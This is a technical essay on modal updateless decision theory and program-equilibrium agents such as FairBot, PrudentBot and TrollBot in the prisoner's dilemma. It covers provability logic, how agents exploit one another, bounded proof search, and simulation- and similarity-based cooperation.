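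The third-party theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires that PA can check any proof FairBot finds. Here the proof may use Π₁ sentences that PA cannot prove, so PA never proves that FairBot cooperates, and modal UDT has no proof that it could exploit FairBot by defecting.

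## Whom does it exploit, and who exploits it?

FairBot, PrudentBot and even a version of modal UDT with a different search order can exploit the original modal UDT agent. Two changes near the end of its search prevent this. The changed agent scores at least 1 against every opponent, but it still doesn't reach mutual cooperation with these three. Modal UDT exploits CooperateBot and some less naive programs.

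### The routes to cooperation

An opponent can exploit the agent only if the agent cooperates, which it does only by passing one of three tests or by default.

| Route to cooperation | What is true if the agent takes it | Opponent's move |
|---|---|---|
| □¬A | PA has proved something false | Impossible if PA is sound |
| □(A → B) | A and A → B | Cooperates |
| □(A → ¬B) | A and A → ¬B | Defects |
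| Default | A, and nothing about B | Either |

Exploitation is therefore possible only through the test for the worst outcome, □(A → ¬B), or a cooperative default.

The audit assumes that PA is sound, but it needs only the weaker assumption that everything PA proves about the outputs of the programs in question is true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives this as the assumption behind FairBot's safety.

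### A repaired agent

The repair is to delete the test □(A → ¬B) and make defection the default. Every step after the test for mutual cooperation then leads to defection, so the equations become shorter.

Cooperate-first: A ↔ □¬A ∨ (¬□(A ∨ B) ∧ □(A → B))

Defect-first: A ↔ ¬□(A ∨ B) ∧ □(A → B)

The repaired agent cooperates only if it proves A → B, so no program defects against it while it cooperates, which is what Barasz and colleagues mean by "unexploitable". This holds even for programs that provability logic cannot describe.

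Both changes are necessary. The defect-first version already defects by default, but FairBot still exploits it through the worst-outcome test. Changing only the default of the cooperate-first version isn't enough. Against a repaired defect-first opponent, the outcomes, with the agent's move listed first, are CD at level 0, DD at level 1, DC at level 2 and CD at every level from 3 onwards, where the agent cooperates because cooperation provably yields 0.

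The repair may look like a patch for one game, but it also follows from a more general idea. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Abram Demski suggests that the agent look for lower bounds on expected payoffs instead of exact values. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent would ask which action provably yields at least 3, then at least 2, then at least 1:

- For 3, the tests are the same as before.
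- For 2, cooperation passes if PA proves A → B. Defection can yield at least 2 only by yielding 3, and that test has already failed.
- For 1, cooperation again needs A → B, while defection always passes.

This is exactly the repaired agent, in either search order.

The repair doesn't change play against an exact copy. PA still proves that the two moves match, so A → B passes and the agent never reaches the part of the search that the repair alters. Both players now defect when the opponent is FairBot, PrudentBot, or a near-copy with a different search order or proof system. Where the table pairs two versions of modal UDT, both are repaired.

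| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate-first against defect-first | CD | DD | DC | DD | DD |
| Cooperate-first, PA against PA+1 | CC | DC | DD | CD | DD |
| Defect-first, PA against PA+1 | DD | CD | DD | DC | DD |
| Cooperate-first against FairBot | CC | DC | DD | CD | DD |
| Defect-first against FairBot | DC | DD | CD | DD | DD |

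PrudentBot makes the same moves as FairBot. In every row, the agent cooperates and the opponent defects at some level. After that level, PA has no proof of A → B, so the agent defects at every later level. The original agent would have gone on to the worst-outcome test or its default.

The repair therefore makes the agent safe without making it more cooperative, and it can lower its score. When two original cooperate-first agents use PA and PA+1, both reach their cooperative defaults and score 2 each. After the repair, they score 1 each.

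Repairing only one player can reverse the result. The original cooperate-first agent gets 0 against the original defect-first agent. If only the cooperate-first agent is repaired, the levels run CD, DD and then DC forever, so it gets 3. The defect-first agent cooperates because it still has the worst-outcome test.

The defect-first equation also shows that the repaired agent differs from CIMCIC in one condition. CIMCIC cooperates exactly when PA proves A → B, and the repaired agent also requires that PA does not prove A ∨ B. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that CIMCIC and PrudentBot cooperate, but the added condition prevents the repaired agent from cooperating with PrudentBot.

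### How the agent gets 3

The agent exploits its opponent whenever PA proves A ∨ B, which means "if the agent defects, the opponent cooperates". Such a proof makes the agent defect, because the only test that can come earlier, □¬A, never decides its actual move. Since the agent defects, the opponent must cooperate for A ∨ B to hold, and the agent gets 3.

If the modal updateless agent defects because PA proves B → A, the opponent defects too. An agent that defects by default may get 3 or 1, so it can exploit an opponent without having proved that it would.

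The cooperate-first agent also exploits a program from Critch and colleagues that, unlike CooperateBot, checks for defection. This program cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects, so B ↔ ¬□¬A. PA can prove A ∨ B by cases. If there is a proof that the agent defects, the chicken rule makes the agent cooperate. If there is no such proof, the program cooperates. The agent therefore defects and gets 3. The program fails to detect this because PA never proves that the agent defects.

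The original defect-first agent also exploits this program, but only by default. The outcomes by level are DD, CD, DC, CC, and then DC at every later level. Both players defect at level 0, so PA does not prove A ∨ B in this match.

### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. In a passage that LaVictoire and colleagues quote, he says that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He compares a player without this capacity to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had also played correctly. Binmore thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational, so his argument supports defecting against CooperateBot but doesn't help with cooperating with other opponents.

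Barasz and colleagues argue that people who find it unfair to exploit a program that always cooperates are too easily thinking of it as a person. They note two limits to their example of the cold virus. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, the host might do well to negotiate with it. If the host cared about the virus about as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. They add that both points apply far more to human beings than to viruses.

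The second point follows from the payoffs used here. Suppose the agent values each of the opponent's points as much as w of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperation is better by 2w − 1 in both cases, so it dominates when w is above one half. Concern for the opponent therefore belongs in the payoffs. If the table already includes it, an agent that cooperates with CooperateBot gives up a point and gains nothing in return.

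The repaired agent scores one point more than CIMCIC against CooperateBot and one point less against each of FairBot and PrudentBot. The two do equally well against DefectBot and their own copies. In a population of these programs, the test for exploitable opponents is therefore worth having only if CooperateBots outnumber FairBots and PrudentBots together. PrudentBot does at least as well as both agents against all of these opponents, so an agent can exploit CooperateBot without losing FairBot's cooperation.

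### A program that returns the agent's own move

Some programs cooperate with everyone, yet one particular agent should still cooperate with them. One such program ignores its actual opponent, runs modal UDT against the program itself, and plays whatever move modal UDT makes there. When modal UDT is the actual opponent, the two moves are equal by definition (B ↔ A). Modal UDT's equation is then the same as against an exact copy, so modal UDT cooperates.

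The returning program therefore cooperates with everyone. DefectBot gets 3 from it, and modal UDT gets only 2. Modal UDT is still right to cooperate. It can't get 3 by defecting, as other programs can, because the returning program would return its defection in this match and both would score 1.

The agent still cooperates if an idle line is added to its code after someone has written the returning program, because PA proves that the edited agent makes the same move as the original.

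The returning program is an "evil" problem of the kind described earlier, so some other versions of modal UDT can do better. PA+2 proves that the program built around the cooperate-first agent cooperates, so a cooperate-first agent that uses PA+2 defects against it and gets 3. The search order matters too:

- A cooperate-first agent exploits the program built around the defect-first agent. The levels run CD and then DC forever, which gives it a proof of A ∨ B.
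- A defect-first agent cooperates with the program built around the cooperate-first agent. The levels run DC, DD and then CC forever. This agent really does miss a point, because the program would have cooperated anyway.

### TrollBot and the search for a best agent

TrollBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduce, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Since PA is sound, any program that TrollBot cooperates with also cooperates with DefectBot and scores 0 against it. CooperateBot scores 2 against TrollBot. FairBot, PrudentBot and modal UDT defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them.

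Nothing the agent does in its match with TrollBot can change TrollBot's move, so it should defect. The original agent cooperates and gets 0. At each level, the moves are the same as in its match with FairBot, because TrollBot also appears to cooperate at first. The repaired agent defects and gets 1.

No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X, one can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. The same problem arises among modal agents. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents ever make different moves against a modal opponent Z, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One such agent cooperates if PA+n proves that its own opponent makes the same move against Z as the first agent does. For large enough n, PA+n proves this of the first agent and never of the second. TrollBot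 is an agent of this kind, with DefectBot as Z. A useful standard for a best agent therefore has to allow some losses to programs that punish good play against others.

A second obstacle is that an agent may be safe against modal agents but not against other programs. JustBot, for example, cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents, JustBot always makes the same move as FairBot and cannot be exploited. But a program can exploit JustBot by recognising FairBot's exact text, cooperating with it and defecting against everyone else. This works because JustBot relies on a proof about its opponent's match with FairBot, not the one JustBot is playing. The repaired agent avoids this problem because A → B is about the current match.

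The third obstacle is that every modal agent has limited lookahead. For each number K, there is a version of WaitFairBot that cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They omit the proof because of its length, but the level-by-level method gives a short one. WaitFairBot defects against everyone at levels 0 to K, so at those levels the agent plays as it would against DefectBot. If K is large enough, the agent has settled on defection by level K. WaitFairBot's proof search takes into account level K and above, so the agent's defection at level K prevents PA+K from proving that the agent cooperates, and both players defect.

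Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot in practice, and they suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough for the modal agents one is likely to meet. They leave open whether this can be made precise. They also suggest looking beyond modal agents. One example is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that no program can exploit that opponent. Such a program would defect against CooperateBot without using DefectBot as a test case.

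### Results against every opponent

The table gives the agent's payoff first. The original versions use their usual defaults, which are cooperation for cooperate-first and defection for defect-first. In the three rows for copies and near-copies, the opponent is repaired only if the agent is. In each column, the returning program is the one built around that column's agent.

| Opponent | Original, cooperate-first | Original, defect-first | Repaired, cooperate-first | Repaired, defect-first |
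|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot or CliqueBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Exact copy | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Near-copy with the other search order | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Near-copy that uses PA+1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Mirror that first checks PA's consistency | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mirror that first checks PA+1's consistency | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
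| FairBot, CIMCIC or JustBot | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot with all true Π₁ sentences | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperates unless PA proves that the agent defects | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Cooperates unless PA proves that the agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Returning program | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| TrollBot | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
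| WaitFairBot with K of 2 or more | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

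## Do the results hold for programs that can actually be run?

FairBots that search only for proofs up to a length limit still cooperate with each other, even if their code and limits differ. Modal UDT has no such guarantee, and two copies of it can fail to cooperate just because one searches much further than the other. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded versions of its results had still not been proved.

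### What a length limit changes

Without an oracle, a program can only check every proof up to some limit, say k characters, and then stop. □ₖX means "PA proves X in at most k characters".

A bounded agent always finishes running, and PA can prove the result of any finished computation by going through it step by step. PA therefore proves what a bounded agent does in every game, but it can never prove which move the cooperate-first agent with an oracle makes. Spurious proofs therefore become possible again for the bounded agent, which is safe from them only if they are all longer than its limit on proof length.

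Slepnev's first agent, from *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), meets this condition without a separate chicken rule. It collects every implication from an action to a payoff that it can prove in at most k characters, then takes the action with the highest payoff. Taking that action makes the implication's premise true, so if PA is sound, the agent receives the payoff it found. Suppose there were a proof, a little shorter than k characters, that the agent doesn't take some action. The agent could then prove that this action yields an impossibly high payoff and would take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. A proof that follows the agent's whole computation does rule out an action, but it is far longer than k characters because it records a search through every proof up to that length.

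A comment on the post shows why the agent needs proofs and not just true statements. Suppose action 1 would yield 1,000 and action 2 would yield 5, but a faulty module assigns 99% probability to the statements "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent then takes action 2, and both statements are true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1.

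Even valid proofs can mislead an agent that doesn't find them itself. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) returns to the choice between 5 and 10, but adds a second program that supplies the agent with a proof. The agent checks the proof and, if it shows that one action is best, takes that action. The supplier looks for a proof of the sentence "taking the 5 yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5". If a proof exists, the supplier finds it, the agent takes the 5, and the sentence is true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence, and the agent takes the 5.

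A programmer could build such a supplier by accident. Suppose the universe performs a long calculation before paying out the 10. A genuine proof that the 10 is better has to include this calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out. An agent that first considers actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first.

### Agents that know their own search order

A runnable program's code specifies the order of its search, so proofs about the program can use that order. Benson-Tilsen studies this effect separately from proof length by keeping the oracle and fixing the order in which the agent tries payoffs.

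In this setting, the agent has finitely many actions, the payoff depends only on the action taken, and PA proves the true payoff of each action. For each action, the agent stores the first payoff on its list that provably follows from that action. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favor of the later action on its list.

Benson-Tilsen's algorithm predicts the agent's choice from each action's true payoff and the payoff the agent tries first for that action. When it compares two actions, the one with the higher true payoff usually wins. The worse action wins if its true payoff and its first-tried payoff are both higher than the better action's first-tried payoff. The algorithm goes through the list once, keeping the winner of each comparison, and the final winner is the agent's choice.

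In the choice between 5 and 10, an agent that tries the payoff 5 first for taking the 5 and the payoff 0 first for taking the 10 therefore takes the 5, because both numbers for taking the 5 exceed 0. If it tries 0 first for both actions, the tie-breaking rule makes it take whichever action comes later on its list. The two stored payoffs would tie only if PA proved that the agent takes neither action. This never happens, but PA cannot rule it out, so the tie-breaking rule still determines what the agent does.

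The same comparison shows why the agent can guarantee the best result only by playing chicken, which here means starting every search at the highest payoff. If the lowest starting payoff is below the highest possible one, the agent may reject the best action. It will choose another action that yields more than that starting payoff, even if the action whose search starts there would have yielded more still.

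This proof assumes that a larger payoff is always possible. With two actions and only the payoffs 0, 5 and 10, the agent could safely start at 10 for the first action and at 5 for the second. It would then choose the first action over a better one only if the first yields more than 5, which here means 10, and no action yields more than 10. The claim therefore needs a small qualification for short lists of payoffs.

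### Löb's theorem with a length limit

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev asks what a program does if it searches all proofs up to a huge limit for one that shows it returns 1, and returns 1 only if it finds one. He posted a proof that it does return 1 on the LessWrong wiki under his user name, Cousin it. The proof follows Löb's theorem but adds a limit at each step:

1. Construct a sentence X equivalent to "if X has a proof of at most n characters, the program returns 1".
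2. Suppose X has such a proof. A somewhat longer proof shows that it exists. Together they give a proof that the program returns 1.
3. If this proof fits within the program's limit, the program finds it and returns 1.
4. The first three steps prove "if X has a proof of at most n characters, the program returns 1", which is equivalent to X.
5. If the resulting proof of X fits within n characters, the condition in X holds, so the program returns 1.

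The number n must therefore be large enough for the proof in the last step. Because that proof mentions both n and the program's limit, a reader asked whether this could always push n past the limit. Slepnev's rough answer was that the length of the proof depends on how hard the numbers are to describe, not on how large they are. A few characters can define a number too long to write out.

Slepnev then considers two programs that may use different limits and proof systems. Each cooperates if it proves that both programs return the same value. The same argument shows that they cooperate, if "provable" is read as "both programs find a proof". Such a program defects against DefectBot, because if it proved that their moves match, it would cooperate and the moves would differ.

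The searches are finite but too long to run in practice. Slepnev guessed that the required proof might have a length of about 10,000, which would mean trying some 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. A commenter estimated that a home computer could search proofs up to a length of about 50, a worldwide computing project 100, and a computer the size of the universe 500. Shortcuts for finding proofs would be harmless if the program ran the full search whenever they failed, but against DefectBot it would still have to complete that search.

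*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a general version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, let f be a computable function, and let □_f(k) p(k) mean that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If the proof system proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number K such that it proves p(k) for all k greater than K.

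The theorem requires f to grow faster than a lower bound, so that the limit leaves enough room for the argument. The proof system must represent computable functions, allow abbreviations and write a number k in a length proportional to its number of digits. Without this compact notation for numbers, writing down the limit could use up all the characters it allows.

Critch applies this to agents that he calls G-fair. An agent with parameter k is G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most k + G(l) characters, where l is the length of the opponent's code. The G(l) term is included because longer programs take more characters to describe and reason about. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both their parameters are large enough, even if their code and parameters differ. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch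 concludes that infinite computing power does not cause this surprising cooperation.

The theorem doesn't apply to modal UDT because modal UDT isn't G-fair. If modal UDT can prove that its opponent cooperates, it can also prove that it will get 3 by defecting, so it defects.

### Modal UDT with a length limit

In the comments on *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev explains that his agent detects when the universe calls a second function that provably returns the same value. This is easy to prove for two copies that have the same code and take no input indicating which player they are. Each finds that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so both cooperate. If the copies take that input, the argument needs some care even for exact copies, because a sentence and its mirror image might have proofs of different lengths.

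If the copies differ only in their limits, and the second copy's limit is large enough to fit a record of the first copy's entire search, then the second copy can prove what the first one does. If the first cooperates, the second proves that defecting yields 3, and defects. If the first defects, the second proves that defecting yields 1, the best it can get, and again defects. The copies therefore never both cooperate.

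Both versions of modal UDT have the same problem if every test has a limit on proof length. The player with the higher limit proves its opponent's move and treats the opponent as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. No earlier test can lead this player to cooperate, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. Two FairBots with high enough limits don't have this near-copy problem.

Limits can also improve modal UDT's result against FairBot, which exploits the original agent when both have oracles. There are two extreme cases:

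- **FairBot's limit is much longer.** If FairBot can record modal UDT's whole search, it can prove modal UDT's actual move. Modal UDT can prove in a few lines that this is so, and hence that FairBot cooperates if modal UDT does. A proof for any earlier test would make PA unsound, so both cooperate and score 2.
- **Modal UDT's limit is much longer.** If FairBot cooperated, modal UDT could prove it and would defect, so FairBot would have proved a falsehood. FairBot therefore defects. Modal UDT can verify this by following FairBot's search, which gives it a proof that defecting leads to mutual defection. Both defect and score 1.

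The first case is a finite counterpart of the match against the FairBot with all true Π₁ sentences. When the limits are closer together, neither argument determines the outcome of the match.

The comments on Slepnev's 2010 post also discuss whether agents with different code could use Löb's theorem to cooperate. One commenter argued that if there were a short proof that the agents' moves match, each agent would conclude that cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting, so both would cooperate and their moves would match. Slepnev replied that the agents cannot complete this argument. To prove that it will cooperate, an agent must show that its search won't also find a higher payoff for defecting, which amounts to assuming that its own proof system is consistent.

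Nesov suggested that the agent act as soon as it has proved a payoff for each action and one is higher. He conjectured that such an agent would play correctly against a near-copy with different syntax or a different time limit, and against programs that always cooperate or always defect. He offered no proof, and Slepnev found the conjecture very hard to believe, but the design does avoid the problem described above, in which the copy with the longer limit keeps searching for a way to get 3 after finding a reason to cooperate. A variant that looks only for proofs favouring cooperation, and defects otherwise, makes the Löbian argument easier, but Slepnev objected that it no longer simply maximises its payoff. Nisan's later agent has the same asymmetry between cooperating and defecting.

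Slepnev also thought that the argument for cooperation would fail if the two players' payoffs were slightly unequal. He reasoned that a general maximiser that could still cooperate would solve every bargaining problem, which seemed very unlikely. Modal UDT with an oracle avoids this difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma because its tests use only the order of the payoffs. Two copies with different payoffs in the usual order still have mirror-image equations and cooperate. But this does not solve games where the players must also agree on how to divide a gain.

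### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a lemma that supports similar cooperation with a shorter proof than Löb's theorem. It states that if PA proves □(□X → X) → X, then PA proves X:

1. X implies □X → X by ordinary logic, so PA proves □X → □(□X → X).
2. Combining this with the assumption gives □X → X.
3. PA has now proved □X → X, so it also proves □(□X → X).
4. The assumption then gives X.

The proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor the principle that □X implies □□X. But the lemma requires a stronger assumption than Löb's theorem does, since Löb's assumption follows from it in the second step of the proof.

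Let E stand for "both players cooperate", and suppose each player cooperates if PA proves □E → E. Then □(□E → E) → E holds by the players' definitions, and Payor's lemma shows that both cooperate. The players can have different code and don't have to prove beforehand that their moves match, but each must be able to prove that the other follows this rule.

With an oracle, this player always makes the same move as FairBot. Löb's theorem makes □(□E → E) equivalent to □E, so the player cooperates exactly when PA proves mutual cooperation. Whenever the opponent has cooperated at every lower level, this player has too, so its condition for cooperating matches FairBot's. The lemma therefore simplifies the proof but doesn't widen the range of partners the player cooperates with. In a program that limits proof length, each box still needs its own limit, and those limits must be compatible.

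### Running the opponent instead of proving things about it

Proofs about some opponents, such as large neural networks, may be impossible to find. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) therefore studies programs that run each other. It builds on Oesterheld's grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its opponent's move.

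This solves the problem of endless simulation. When two grounded FairBots meet, each simulation may start another, but with probability 1 the chain ends when a program cooperates without simulating anything. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate, even if their code differs or they use different values of ε.

A near-copy only has to be able to run its opponent and get an answer, without knowing how the opponent reasons. As Cooper and colleagues point out, programs of this kind respond identically to any two opponents that act the same. The drawback is that DefectBot exploits the grounded FairBot with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε against it, so cooperating with the grounded FairBot gives a higher payoff as long as ε is below one half.

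With three players, programs that simulate both opponents can keep starting new simulations without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which they all use to decide when to stop. The programs can then sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could force it down to. Without the shared sequence, simulation-based programs cannot reach all of them.

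### Measuring how similar the players are

Some programs use much cruder evidence. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls an open-source prisoner's dilemma tournament in which many programs cooperated if the opponent's code contained a particular string. He thought the strategy didn't quite make sense on reflection, but that simple text checks could be better than nothing for a program with little computing time. Two near-copies using such a check only need to share the string to cooperate, but a defector can include it too.

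*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) replaces access to source code with a single number that measures how differently the two players make the present decision. The number might come from a trusted mediator. In the simplest case, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the difference between the two players' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player.

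Suppose the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If they are ½ and ¾, the difference is ¼, and the players cooperate with probabilities ¼ and ½ respectively. The probability of cooperation therefore falls gradually as the players become less alike, whereas with modal UDT a small change to the code can end cooperation altogether.

When a player lowers its threshold, both players defect more often. With the payoffs used here, the effects on that player's expected payoff cancel exactly. If it lowers its threshold from 1 by a small amount d, it defects with probability 2d and its opponent with probability d, so its expected payoff stays at 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but the players have no positive reason to keep to it. If the payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator, with the other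 payoffs unchanged, lowering the threshold reduces the player's payoff.

Much depends on how the difference between programs is measured. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that the right measure can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the payoff the other could hold it to. The proof uses a measure that is 0 if the opponent is exactly the intended program and 1 otherwise. This measure requires an exact match, as CliqueBot does. A measure based on the amount of shared text would also be misleading for near-copies of modal UDT, because the cooperate-first and defect-first versions have almost the same code, yet one exploits the other.

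Players also have to learn to use the signal. In the paper's experiments, policies that started out random and took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up defecting, but policies that had first been trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies reached partly cooperative equilibria.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation among large language models. Its theoretical part represents the degree of similarity by a number b between 0 and 1. In a form of the prisoner's dilemma, it finds that cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above a threshold, and defection is the only equilibrium when b is below it. The number b can naturally be read as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, with its choice otherwise independent. Under the payoffs used here, a player who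 switches to cooperation then loses 1 point for certain and gains 2 points with probability b, so cooperation is better if b is greater than one half. Two near-copies would need only a credible estimate of how likely their moves are to match, rather than a proof that they do.

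## Is the fault in updateless reasoning or in this formal version of it?

The formal version causes most of the agent's failures. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that looks best in advance. Against FairBot, that policy is to be provably cooperative, which modal UDT never is. But the theory itself also has a gap, because it doesn't settle which of several possible agreements two updateless agents with different code should reach.

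### Does the agent deserve its name?

LaVictoire was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" because the agent doesn't do what one would intuitively expect of updateless decision theory. The complaint accompanied the proof that no modal agent can win both of the left-or-right problems. LaVictoire distinguishes universes that run the agent, which the optimality theorem covers, from universes that predict its move by looking for proofs about it.

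In Newcomb's problem, the agent's payoff depends on how the predictor makes its prediction. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent, and the agent takes only the second box and gets 1,000,000. In a variant, the predictor fills the second box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. Taking both boxes then yields 1,001,000 if the second is full and 1,000 if it is empty, while taking only the second yields 1,000,000 or 0. The payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the predictor follows FairBot's rule, so the agent moves as it does against FairBot. With their usual defaults, both original versions of modal UDT take only the second box and find it empty. The repaired versions take both boxes and get 1,000. A program that always takes only the second box gets 1,000,000.

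Updateless reasoning is supposed to do well on Newcomb's problem, so LaVictoire's complaint is justified there. It is less convincing as a judgment of the whole agent, because modal UDT does what the theory recommends against its exact copies and against the FairBot that knows all true Π₁ sentences. LaVictoire's proof also applies to every modal decision theory, so no other formula of this kind would fully deserve the name either.

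### Is FairBot an unfair opponent?

One defence of the agent is that it fails only on problems that no theory should have to handle. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls the prisoner's dilemma "trivial" for an agent with an oracle if the players have identical payoffs and algorithms. It rates the problem as moderately difficult if the algorithms differ and very difficult if the payoffs differ. According to another comment in the thread, there is a good account of "fair" problems, where easy proofs connect actions to outcomes, but not of even slightly unfair ones. In the replies, Slepnev claims a solution only for identical agents.

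In the matches already worked out, the boundary lies elsewhere. Modal UDT cooperates with a program whose code is nothing like its own if PA proves that their moves match, and copies with different payoffs cooperate if the payoffs are in the usual order. But the cooperate-first agent fails against the mirror that checks PA's consistency, even though its payoff there depends only on its action.

Slepnev's example of an unfair problem is a universe that rewards an agent for having a particular algorithm rather than for what it does. Anyone can construct such a universe to punish any decision theory, so losing in one is little evidence against the theory. FairBot doesn't pose this kind of problem, because it does not examine its opponent's text and responds in the same way to any two programs that PA proves equivalent.

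FairBot does fail a stricter test of fairness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who developed a close relative of updateless decision theory, defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not how it decides. CooperateBot and the original modal UDT both cooperate with FairBot, but FairBot cooperates only with CooperateBot, because PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates but can't prove that modal UDT does. FairBot is therefore unfair by this standard, which also explains why the optimality theorem doesn't apply to it.

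But a problem can be unfair in this sense and still be one that a good agent should solve. Wei Dai made this point about a related problem, in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. Dai asked why we should define a class of fair problems that excludes this one if some decision theory could handle it without doing worse on others. By that standard, losing one of LaVictoire's two problems is excusable, because no modal agent can win both. But PrudentBot gets 2 from FairBot and still gets 3 from CooperateBot, so even if we call FairBot unfair, modal UDT lacks an ability that another modal agent has.

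The comments on Slepnev's post also discuss an opponent that is harder to dismiss. It cooperates exactly when PA proves that the two players make the same move, which is the relation that makes copies of modal UDT cooperate. Slepnev guessed that the 2011 agent would stop without choosing and that this opponent would defect, on the argument that PA cannot prove that the agent won't play chicken and so cannot prove that the moves match. A commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, PA could not prove that the agent's move equals itself. Slepnev accepted the objection, and the commenter came to think cooperation more likely.

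If the opponent has no chicken rule of its own, evaluating the match level by level confirms Slepnev's guess. Suppose the agent first checks whether PA rules out its cooperation.

| Level | Why the agent moves as it does | Agent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PA seems to prove that it won't cooperate | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | PA seems to prove that it won't defect | defects | cooperates |
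| 2 | Cooperating seems to yield 2, defecting 3 | defects | defects |
| 3 | Defecting has yielded both 3 and 1 | stops | defects |

From level 3 on, the agent has no provable payoff for defecting, so it never chooses an action. If it checks defection first, it stops at the same level. Modal UDT does no better, since this opponent makes the same moves against it as FairBot does. The opponent would cooperate with any program that provably matched it, so the agent's failure can hardly be blamed on the opponent's unfairness.

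### Judging an action by cases that cannot happen

Fallenstein instead blamed the agent's mistaken view of what would happen if it acted otherwise. A model of PA is any collection of objects in which PA's axioms are true. The ordinary numbers form one model, but others contain extra "numbers", and some of these can encode what looks like a proof of a false statement. The levels used in the tables represent such models. PA proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome follows" exactly when the outcome occurs in every model where the agent takes the action.

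The agent must judge any action it doesn't really take by models that don't describe the real world. The chicken rule guarantees that such models exist. In them, the agent takes the action because PA appears to prove that it won't. Fallenstein worries that an outcome might depend on this unusual feature.

Her example has two actions and three outcomes, to which we can assign payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it yields 0. If the agent took action 1, a sound system could not have proved that it wouldn't, so the agent would get 10. Modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2. The table shows why this happens for a version that tests action 1 first.

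| Level | First test that passes | Does PA seem to rule out action 1? | Action taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 yields 10 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Action 2 yields 10 | No | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | Action 2 yields 5 | No | 2 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, so PA proves that action 1 yields 0. If the agent tests action 2 first, it takes action 1 only at level 1. But PA still seems to rule out action 1 at that level, and the payoff is again 0.

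Fallenstein's proof that the agent takes action 2 applies when the agent uses PA. Whether a stronger system helps depends on the search order. An agent that tests action 1 first and uses PA+1 takes action 1 at every level and gets 10. An agent that tests action 2 first gets 5 whichever PA+n it uses. It takes action 2 up to level n, which makes PA seem to rule out action 1, so when it tries action 1 at level n + 1, it gets 0. It then returns to action 2 permanently.

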